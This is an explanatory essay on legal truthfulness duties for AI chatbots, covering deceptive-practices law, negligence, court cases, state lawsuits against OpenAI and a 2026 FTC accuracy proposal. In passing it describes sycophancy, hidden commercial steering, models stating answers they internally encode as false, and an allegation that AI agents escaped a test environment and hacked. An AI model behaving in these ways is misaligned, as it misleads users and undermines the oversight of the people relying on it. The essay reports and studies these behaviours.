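# Should the law hold AI systems to the truthfulness standards of advertisers and advisers?

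## What the law already asks of speakers, and why chatbots fit it badly

Truthfulness standards are legal rules against false or misleading statements. For example, consumer law forbids sellers from misleading buyers, and defamation law lets people sue over damaging falsehoods about them. Legislators and judges wrote nearly all of these rules with human speakers in mind. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text by predicting likely next words) now answer questions about medicine, law, products and named people. Courts in several countries have had to decide whether the existing rules apply to those answers, and who is responsible when an answer is false.

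In an early case from Hangzhou, in eastern China, a man used a chatbot in June 2025 to look up a university for a sibling's application, and it gave him false information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a campus that did not exist, while City News Service reports that the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it proved wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

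The court found that nobody had broken a legal duty, for reasons that Cai sets out in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. A chatbot is not a legal person, so its offer of money bound nobody. It is a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and had taken what Song and Wang describe as the technical measures common in the industry, and the judges accepted that as reasonable care. The user had not shown any harm either, because the false answer had not affected his later decisions, according to Sixth Tone.

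A human adviser who makes this sort of mistake can be in more legal trouble. In the 1995–96 school year a guidance counsellor in Iowa told Bruce Sain, a high-school basketball player, that a course in technical communications would count towards his eligibility for college sport. The school never submitted the course for approval, so Sain fell a third of a credit short and lost a five-year scholarship. Iowa's highest court let his negligence claim go forward in *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (on FindLaw). Unlike the man in Hangzhou, Sain had suffered a loss. He had also asked a person whose job included answering that question, and the school knew or should have known that he was relying on the reply.

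### Duties by role and state of mind

Neither case relied on a general duty to tell the truth, because there isn't one. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched European Union law for such a duty and found only limited ones, tied to particular sectors and professions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones, until they infringe someone else's rights. American law is similar. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about a man who had lied about winning a military medal, four Supreme Court justices found no "general exception" to free speech for false statements (reprinted in Oxford University Press, 2013). Lying under oath is still a crime, but the justices explained that perjury loses its protection because it threatens the integrity of court judgments, not simply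 because it is false (FindLaw).

Liability depends on the speaker's role and usually also on their state of mind. A witness commits perjury only by saying something under oath that they do not believe. An adviser can be liable for an honest but careless mistake. A seller can be liable without being dishonest or careless. The table sets out four standards, mainly as they stand in American law.

| Standard | Who owes the duty | To whom | Fault needed | Who can sue |
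|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | Businesses dealing with consumers | Consumers | None: the conduct need only be likely to mislead | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); under state statutes, state officials and often consumers |
| Negligent misstatement or malpractice | Professionals, and others whose business is supplying information | Clients, and a limited group known to rely on the information | Negligence: less care than a reasonable person would take | The person who relied on the statement and suffered loss |
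| Fiduciary duty (loyalty and care towards someone who depends on one's judgment) | Trustees, lawyers, some financial advisers | The client or beneficiary | Often none for an undisclosed conflict of interest; carelessness for poor work | The client or beneficiary, sometimes a regulator |
| Defamation | Anyone who communicates a damaging falsehood about a person to others | The person described | Usually at least negligence; for public figures, "actual malice" | The person described |

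"Actual malice" has nothing to do with spite. It means knowing that a statement was false, or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

The rule in the first row is the broadest. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It need not show that anybody was deceived. State laws can be as broad. According to the NCLC, Alabama's consumer statute does not require officials to prove intent or knowledge. The speaker's belief still matters when a claim is phrased as an opinion, which the FTC treats as actionable if it is "not honestly held". When a chatbot's output reads "I think this is the best plan for you", it is hard to say whose opinion that is.

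The duty in the negligence row covers fewer speakers than it appears to. Judges feared unlimited liability for bad information, so for purely financial loss they confined the duty to certain speakers. In Iowa, as explained in *Sain*, only people in the business or profession of supplying information owe it, and information given free or incidentally to another service creates no such duty. (When careless information causes physical injury, ordinary negligence rules apply and more speakers owe a duty.) A company that sells chatbot subscriptions does seem to be in that business. But the court imposed the duty partly because a professional knows how the client will use the information and can weigh the risk of getting it wrong, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot mostly doesn't know how its answers will be used.

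### Claims about an AI and claims by an AI

A company's statements to customers about its AI need different treatment from statements in the AI's output about everything else, though people often treat them as the same.

Marketing belongs to the first kind. Wachter and colleagues compare several companies' promotional claims with their disclaimers. Microsoft, for example, told customers that its Bing chatbot was "like having a research assistant", while a notice warned of responses that "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate or inappropriate". Human employees wrote both statements, and a regulator can check them against the product's measured performance. Ordinary advertising law covers such claims, even though the product is new. The disclaimer does not settle the matter, since in the FTC's view fine print may not correct a misleading overall impression.

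The answer about the false campus belongs to the second kind. No employee wrote it, approved it or saw it before the user did. One chatbot produces an enormous number of such answers, most of them for a single reader, so there is no single advertisement for a regulator to remove.

Some outputs fall under both headings, such as the Hangzhou chatbot's offer of compensation, which was machine output about the service itself. A shop's chatbot that describes the shop's goods produces something very close to advertising copy, and courts have had less trouble with such descriptions than with answers about the wider world.

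### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker has reason to believe, including how sure the speaker is. Sain's counsellor was inaccurate but honest, since he apparently believed what he said about the course. Someone who says what he believes to be false is dishonest even if it turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes the usual philosophical account, on which a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

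Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true:

- A chatbot gives 100 answers and states 90% confidence in each; if 90 are true, it is well calibrated.
- If only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Calibration is useful here because anyone with enough of a model's answers and an answer key can measure it without first deciding whether the model believes anything. But it covers only part of honesty, because a well-calibrated model can still leave out the fact the user most needs.

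### Four ways to a false answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to point out that quite different processes could have produced the same sentence. Lawyers would want to know which process produced it.

The model may have hallucinated, meaning that it had no good information and fluently produced a plausible but false statement, without anyone having designed it to mislead. The fake campus was probably a hallucination too. Rules that require a speaker to know that a statement is false are almost impossible to apply here, because the company's engineers knew that the model would sometimes be wrong, but not that it would be wrong about this supplement. A claimant has to argue instead about how they trained, tested and labelled the product.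 The Hangzhou judges examined that conduct and found it good enough.

Or the training data may have contained mixed or negative evidence, and the model may have endorsed the supplement because the user seemed to like it. Researchers call this sycophancy. It arises when developers train models on human ratings and the raters reward agreement over accuracy. A human flatterer usually knows that he is flattering, whereas this tendency builds up from thousands of small ratings and perhaps nobody chose it. Sycophancy also complicates causation, because a user who already believed in the supplement will struggle to prove that the chatbot's answer changed anything.

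Undisclosed steering is different because somebody chose it. A developer might tune a model to favour a sponsor's supplement, or to keep users talking, and not tell them. Shi and colleagues' third scenario is close to this, since the false belief serves an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. Existing law can address the developer's decision, and the rules on misleading omissions and undisclosed conflicts of interest seem well suited to it. Steering is hard to prove, however, because an answer can mislead through selective emphasis without containing a false sentence, and the evidence of intent is in the developer's training records.

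The last possibility is that the output contradicts the model's own information. Shi and colleagues cite research in which models encoded a correct answer internally but gave a wrong one. This can overlap with the other processes, and a sycophantic answer may well be an example. Such output is also the closest to a lie, which is why people are tempted to ask what the model "knew".

It is hard to establish what a chatbot believed when it made a statement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false, which is almost the same as the definition for humans. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cautions researchers against such language unless experiments have shown that the model kept an accurate representation while giving out false information. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception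 Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. A judge trying to determine what a chatbot believed might therefore get one answer from the original conversation and another from a reconstruction. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) denies that current models have intentions at all.

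Shi and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting as deceptive any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. Consumer law took much the same approach long ago, when regulators began judging sellers' claims by what buyers would understand rather than what the seller meant.

This partly supports *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues that long-standing general rules can govern AI and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench big companies and become outdated. The argument looks right for deceptive practices and much of negligence, where courts can judge the effect of a statement or the conduct of a firm. It is weaker for rules that depend on what a speaker knew. Unless the law has some way to attribute the model's information to the company, courts can examine only the knowledge of people who never saw the statement.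 Other writers would fill this gap with new duties aimed at what Wachter and colleagues call "careless speech" or what Evans and co-authors call "negligent falsehoods".

### Developer, deployer and user

Wachter and colleagues assume that an AI system cannot hold the duty. That leaves three candidates: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who offers it to the public in a product or service; and the user, who types the question and may pass the answer on. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it puts its own model's summaries above its search results.

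The law is easy to apply to users who already have a legal duty. A copywriter who publishes a false product description is responsible for it whether she or a model wrote it. Someone who only reads a wrong answer has no such duty, though failing to check it might reduce the damages he can recover.

In Germany, a company called Aesthetify, run by two doctors, put a chatbot on its website that falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. A consumer organisation sued over the claim as misleading. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the false claims and held the doctors responsible regardless of the data behind the chatbot. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The result is not surprising, since the doctors knew their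 own qualifications and could easily have tested whether the chatbot stated them correctly.

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich dealt with a case in which Google was both developer and deployer. Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries Google's own statements and gave no weight to the defence that users know AI makes mistakes. In Hangzhou, warnings to users had helped the company. The two outcomes can be reconciled because the man in Hangzhou had been warned himself, while the Munich publishers were not part of the conversation, and telling readers to double-check does little to protect the reputation of the people they are reading about.

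The law is hardest to apply when, as is common, a deployer builds on another firm's model. The deployer cannot retrain the model, and the developer may never learn what the deployer uses it for. Wachter and colleagues think it is easier to extend a professional's duties to the maker of a narrow tool, such as a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency, because the tool does roughly the professional's job. A general-purpose model has no single job on which to base a standard.

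As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision like the one from Hamm. Companies in the United States may also invoke Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or put part of the blame on someone else. When a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved, defendants will usually want to shift some of the blame.

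## Deceptive-practices law applied to what a chatbot says

Deceptive-practices law is probably the easiest of the four standards to apply to a machine, because it doesn't require proof of what the speaker knew or how careful it was. Under the American test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is less clear how the law applies to a chatbot's own answers than to advertisements for the chatbot, and enforcers have mostly focused on the advertisements.

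### What an enforcer must show

According to the FTC's guidance on food advertising, its lawyers start by identifying what a seller has represented. A representation can be express or implied, and an omission counts if it leaves buyers with a false belief. Deceptive practices go beyond statements, and the FTC's examples include failing to perform promised services and selling "systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures". A chatbot that is regularly wrong about some subject might fit that description even if no single answer is a representation by the company.

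Whether a message is likely to mislead depends on its net impression, which is what a reasonable person would take away from all of it, including the pictures, the layout and whatever the seller left out. An advertisement can be literally true and still mislead. If a seller targets a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, and misleading a significant minority is enough.

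The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also does not have to prove that anyone was injured, as the American advertisers' association notes in an outline of advertising law (ANA, 2025).

The test does not require intent because the law aims to protect buyers, and a sincere mistake misleads them just as a lie does. Intent matters when a court decides on the remedy. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of getting refunds through the courts. State penalties can be heavier. Florida penalizes a "willful" violation by up to $10,000, but a violation counts as willful there even if the company only should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

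Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement the FTC calls substantiation. The evidence required depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. A company can break this rule even if its claim later turns out to be true, so the rule is closer to a test of honesty than of accuracy.

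Substantiation is hard to apply to chatbot output because a company cannot have evidence for a sentence the model has not yet generated. The company can have evidence about the system, such as test results showing how often it answers a given type of question correctly. It can also make the model answer from documents that employees have checked. Requiring this seems fair for a shop whose chatbot describes the shop's own goods, but demanding for a company whose chatbot will discuss anything.

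### One wrong answer from a mortgage servicer

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mortgage servicer's chatbot that misstates repayment terms. (UDAP stands for unfair and deceptive acts or practices, and a servicer collects the monthly payments on a loan.) Suppose a borrower asks the chatbot how late she can pay, and it replies that there is no late fee until the 20th of the month, but her contract puts the deadline at the 15th. She pays on the 18th and the servicer charges her a fee.

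The reply is an express statement about the cost of paying late, on the servicer's own website. The borrower was reasonable to believe it, because the servicer has her contract. A notice telling her to check the answer would not help much, since the servicer is the obvious place to check. The statement was also material because she chose her payment date based on it. It makes no difference that another company built the model or that nobody at the servicer knew about the error.

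The chatbot's average accuracy would not be much of a defence either. If it answers 100,000 questions about late fees in a month with 99% accuracy, it still gives borrowers 1,000 wrong answers. In Florida, a court that counted each wrong answer as a willful violation could in theory impose $10 million in penalties for that month. A low error rate would probably matter more to an official deciding whether to bring the case.

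Finding someone to bring a deceptive-practices claim may be the harder part. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, ordered its staff to stop investigative work early in 2025, according to Gillis and colleagues. Every state has a deceptive-practices statute, and nearly all let consumers sue. But seven states exempt most lenders and creditors, and Mississippi has so many restrictions that private suits are nearly impossible.

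### The same answer from a general-purpose assistant

Now suppose the borrower asks a general-purpose assistant, which also tells her the 20th. She pays late and loses the same amount.

The materiality requirement still applies to what a chatbot says. In a statement on disguised advertising, the FTC (2016) describes a material claim as one likely to affect consumers' conduct or decisions about a product, and that description does not require the product to be the speaker's own.

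The case is weakest on the reasonable-consumer element. The assistant's developer has never seen her contract, and she would realise this if she thought about it. The correct date is on her monthly statement, and the chat window probably carries a warning about mistakes. The developer can argue that a reasonable person would check such an answer before relying on it. That argument is much weaker if she had uploaded the contract and the assistant misread it. It is also weaker if the developer's advertisements show people running their household finances with the assistant, because then the developer encouraged the reliance.

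It is also less clear that the developer has represented anything about late fees, since the borrower chose the subject and the developer doesn't sell mortgages or mortgage advice specifically. An enforcer can avoid this problem by challenging the advertisement that called the assistant reliable, or the practice of selling a service that is often wrong without adequate warning. The wrong answer the borrower received is then one piece of evidence, and the enforcer needs many more like it.

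### Hallucinations as deception or abuse

Gillis and colleagues think that some hallucinations plausibly meet the definition of deception. They point out that people already ask general chatbots about money and health, and that tax preparers, insurers and healthcare firms are putting chatbots into their own services. Their argument is stronger for the chatbots in these firms' services, for the same reasons that the servicer's case is stronger than the developer's. They argue by analogy, in a short passage near the end of a paper on discrimination in lending, and the main decision they rely on is about fuel cards.

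Gillis and colleagues also suggest using the ban on "abusive" practices in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a product, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the provider to act for them. They emphasise reliance, because borrowers trust a loan servicer's chatbot, and the same kind of trust is exploited when a tax bot makes up deductions.

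A servicer whose chatbot makes random errors, giving some dates too late and others too early, does not obviously "exploit" anybody, unless it notices that the errors bring in fees and leaves them uncorrected. Interference with understanding seems to fit better, because it does not require the company to have gained anything. Either way, the ban covers only companies that offer consumer financial products or services and firms that supply them, so it would reach the servicer's chatbot much more easily than a general-purpose assistant.

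Nearly every chatbot provider would answer such a claim by pointing to its warnings. Gillis and colleagues quote the one on OpenAI's ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The FTC doubts that fine print, or any "pro forma statements or disclaimers", can fix an otherwise deceptive message. In *FTC v. FleetCor* (2022), the fuel-card case, the company had advertised savings per gallon and put the limits on those savings in fine print. The judge held that "the tiny, inscrutable print of the disclaimers does not cure the net impression".

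FleetCor's disclaimers failed partly because they were so hard to read. ChatGPT's warning is short and in plain English, but it appears whether the answer is almost certainly right or little better than a guess, so it doesn't help the borrower decide whether to check this particular date. A court could still decide that the warning puts a reasonable user of a general assistant on notice. A mortgage servicer would have more trouble relying on the same warning, because it would be disclaiming information about its own contracts.

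### What the FTC has enforced

In September 2024, the FTC made its first big push by announcing five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against business-opportunity schemes that promised customers easy income using AI. The best-known of the five was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, which made this a straightforward substantiation case. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

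The fifth case, against Rytr, was the only one in the group that depended on what a model wrote. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, with particulars the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use these reviews to deceive shoppers. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

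Cases about advertised accuracy rates have held up better. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, slightly better than chance. The agency alleged that Workado had built the model to classify academic writing but sold it for general use. The settlement bars Workado from advertising the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

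Texas had reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's investigators concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such numbers.

In these two cases consumer law came close to regulating the truth of outputs, because each company had advertised its error rate. Officials could compare the advertised rate with a measured one without having to establish what any model believed or whether any particular customer had relied on a false answer. But a company has this duty only if it makes such a claim. The FTC has much less to test if a competitor with a worse product publishes no figures, and vague praise may be exempt as "puffery", the legal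 term for boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally.

The FTC has since turned to the biggest developers. On 14 October 2026 it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). It asked for marketing materials and records on security incidents and safeguards. The demands open an investigation but do not accuse either company of deception, and they are separate from the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

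### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further and filed lawsuits. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

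The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also charge that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Much of the evidence concerns conversations about suicide, violence and delusions, but it also includes dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

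The table sorts Florida's deception count and most of Arizona's counts by where each state says the wrong lies. Its sources are the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) and Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the Arizona suit.

| Where the alleged wrong lies | Florida | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statements | ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks, and goes through adequate safety testing | Statements on safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings |
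| What the company left unsaid | ChatGPT's dangers | Use of sycophancy and human-like design to make users dependent; hacking by AI agents that got out of a test environment |
| ChatGPT's outputs | First-person pronouns and emotive language that suggest human characteristics | "Unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice |

Arizona also has a group of counts about age checks and safety testing, which concern the product's design.

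Neither entry in the bottom row treats a false answer as a deceptive statement. Florida's entry concerns how ChatGPT presents itself. Arizona's concerns wrong answers, but the state calls them unfair instead of deceptive. Under the federal version of the unfairness test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. OpenAI can therefore cite all of ChatGPT's correct and useful answers as benefits, which it could not do if each false answer were a deceptive act.

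Florida cites wrong answers mainly to show that OpenAI's advertising was false. The company's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman promoted the GPT-5 model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state contrasts these claims with research in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. It also cites court filings with invented cases and a tax answer telling a user that no accountant was necessary. It alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

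The evidence does not closely match the advertisements. A high error rate on news questions is little evidence of errors on crop records, and the research covered several companies' products. Florida will have to persuade a court that the campaign gave the net impression that ChatGPT is reliable at nearly everything. OpenAI can reply that "Ph.D. level experts" is puffery and that ChatGPT itself displays a warning. But the warning is a weaker defense than it looks, because a consumer sees the advertisement first and may have subscribed before reading the warning.

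Florida has also pleaded fraud, which is harder to prove. Fraud ordinarily requires that the speaker knew a statement was false and that the victim relied on it. The state alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and that Floridians relied on the company's assurances when deciding to use ChatGPT. Proving only that OpenAI should have known would be enough for a civil penalty under the consumer statute, but may not establish fraud.

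The allegations about sycophancy could be the most important for honesty. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations "regardless of truth" because longer conversations bring in more data and subscriptions. If the state proved that, it would have shown undisclosed steering, and a court could treat the company's silence about it as a deceptive omission without deciding whether any particular answer was false. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the October suits rely for now on limited known evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. Records of such a design decision would be inside the company, and the states can get them only if the cases reach the stage where the parties exchange evidence.

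OpenAI responded to the October suits in a statement printed in the Platformer article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The statement addresses the charge about children's safety but not the one about reliability.

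The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, and some also want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas had also sued by late October. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has been trying to keep the Florida case away from a state jury. The states' claims are still allegations, and a settlement might change ChatGPT without any judge deciding whether a false answer can be a deceptive act.

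### Utah's statute and the European rule

Under Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. A business must also tell consumers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and members of licensed professions must disclose this without being asked in some high-risk conversations.

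The Act attributes a customer-facing chatbot's statements to the business that uses it, but it doesn't change what counts as deception. Utah's main consumer statute lists many deceptive acts that a seller commits only "knowingly or intentionally", so the servicer in the mortgage example couldn't blame the chatbot but could still argue that nobody at the company knew the date was wrong. A state that wanted its law to cover hallucinations would do better to remove the knowledge requirement as well.

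The European Union has no such requirement. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from giving false information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice applied it in 2015 to a case very like the mortgage example. A Hungarian customer who wanted to cancel his cable service asked the company, UPC, which period his last bill covered. An employee gave him the wrong date, so he cancelled at the wrong time and paid about €18 too much.

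The court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading commercial practice. It did not matter that the mistake was unintentional, the sum was small, or he could have found the right date himself. The reasoning applies easily to a chatbot that answers for a company about its own bills. It also rules out the argument that the customer should have checked, which is the one that would most help an American defendant.

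A general-purpose assistant is a harder case in Europe too. The directive covers conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. UPC's employee was answering a question about UPC's own service, but an assistant that gives the wrong date for another company's mortgage supplies only the answer. A court would have to decide whether a false answer is a misleading statement about a product or just a bad product, and the UPC judgment does not settle that.

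## The US trade regulator's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about what companies wrote in their advertisements. In July 2026 the agency proposed to also look at how companies shape their models' answers. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers a model towards an aim that they don't expect and that it hasn't disclosed. A policy statement explains how the agency interprets its existing powers and plans to use them, but it creates no new law. This one is based on the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

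The White House had asked for the statement. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against the "patchwork" of state AI laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law preempts (overrides) state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). By then Colorado had repealed the law that the order singled out (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026) and replaced it with a weaker one.

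The commissioners voted 2-0 for the draft, and the FTC asked for public comments by 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the draft on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638) and still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. The FTC does not appear to have finalised, changed or used it since then.

### The FTC's argument

The law firm Steptoe summarises the draft page by page. The argument has four steps:

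1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Customers rely on this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that steers its system towards some other aim without telling users therefore misleads them, whatever its motive.
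4. A state law that forces a company to mislead users conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

The evidence for the first step is mostly marketing, such as xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that people buy these systems as tools for solving problems, and that nobody expects them to work towards a hidden goal. To illustrate the third step, it imagines a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices". The FTC would treat the company the same way whether it did this out of conviction, to avoid bad publicity, or because it was worried about a state law.

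### What the FTC would leave alone

The FTC's proposal exempts ordinary hallucinations, which the agency attributes to the limits of the technology. A company could still face enforcement for misstating how often its model hallucinates, according to another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Texas had already used that theory against Pieces Technologies in 2024.

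The FTC also exempts some deliberate steering. Developers may block output that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and may limit answers for cybersecurity reasons. The FTC accepts that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance, and that some people ask for inaccurate output, for example as entertainment. Zweifel-Keegan quotes the passage.

A company can pursue any other aim if it tells users in a way that changes what they expect. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that later marketing outweighs. The more surprising the aim, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The FTC offers very little guidance on wording. Arnold & Porter considers it unclear whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. Steptoe thinks a prominent notice of this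 kind would satisfy both the FTC and a state like Colorado.

Despite its title, the proposal is mainly about honesty, specifically the company's rather than the model's. A developer whose model gets a third of its answers wrong would not be liable under this theory if it is doing its best and doesn't exaggerate how well the model works. But a developer whose model is nearly always right could be liable if it has secretly tilted the few answers that matter to it. According to Moriarty, the theory covers what companies claim about their models and does not make a model's false statement deceptive in itself. Most of the false answers that users complain about are probably hallucinations, and the proposal would not change how the law treats those.

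### Three cases

The borrower's general-purpose assistant hallucinated her mortgage deadline, and nobody had steered it towards the wrong date. The proposal therefore helps her only if the developer had also understated the assistant's error rate.

Developers have to decide how confident a model should be before it answers instead of admitting uncertainty, as the law firm ZwillGen points out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (ZwillGen, 2026). A low threshold gives users more answers but also more false dates. ZwillGen treats this as a normal engineering trade-off, and usually it will be. But a developer might set the threshold low because people spend longer with a chatbot that always has an answer. A false date would then result partly from a technical limitation and partly from a hidden commercial aim, and the FTC's distinction does not settle which should count.

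Now suppose the borrower asks whether she should refinance, and the developer has tuned the assistant to favour a lender that pays the developer for referrals. Every sentence in the answer may be true, even though the answer doesn't disclose that preference.

The FTC's theory works well here. The developer chose the aim, the borrower would not expect it, and it affects which loan she takes. It is enough to show that the payment changed the recommendation, so nobody has to work out which loan is best for her. The FTC's examples are all political, but Moriarty notes that the same reasoning covers paid product recommendations and expectations about how a chatbot uses personal data. Existing rules on disguised advertising and paid endorsements would probably cover the crude versions of this. The proposal would help most when there is no advertisement and the preference exists only in how the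 developer trained the model.

The FTC had in mind companies that adjust AI systems to avoid discrimination, which is the hardest case. The agency predicts that companies facing liability for discriminatory outcomes will sacrifice accuracy to "so-called 'equity'" and hide the loss. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) warns financial firms that the proposal could change how they use AI tools.

Whether an adjustment reduces a model's accuracy depends on how accurate the model was beforehand. Suppose a lender buys a model that correctly predicts a 10% default rate for most applicants. For applicants from one ethnic group, it predicts 20%, but only 12% default.

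- If the developer lowers the group's figure from 20% to 12%, the model becomes more accurate.
- If the developer lowers it to 10%, so that both groups look the same, the model is less accurate than it could be, though still closer to the truth than before.

Only the step from 12% to 10% looks like suppression of accuracy. The lender may well have wanted even that step because it reduced its legal risk. A customer who asked for an adjustment has not been deceived by it.

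Critics rightly object that correcting bias can raise accuracy. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked badly for women and people with darker skin until developers broadened the training data. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. Some adjustments do reduce accuracy to increase equality, and a company that advertises its model as the most accurate predictor available ought to mention them. But the FTC is wrong to write as though most adjustments have this effect.

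### The claim to override state law

Federal law can preempt a conflicting state law when it is impossible to obey both, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC can't easily use the impossibility argument, because it says itself that a company that discloses its aims is not deceiving anyone. A company could therefore comply with both laws by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling its customers.

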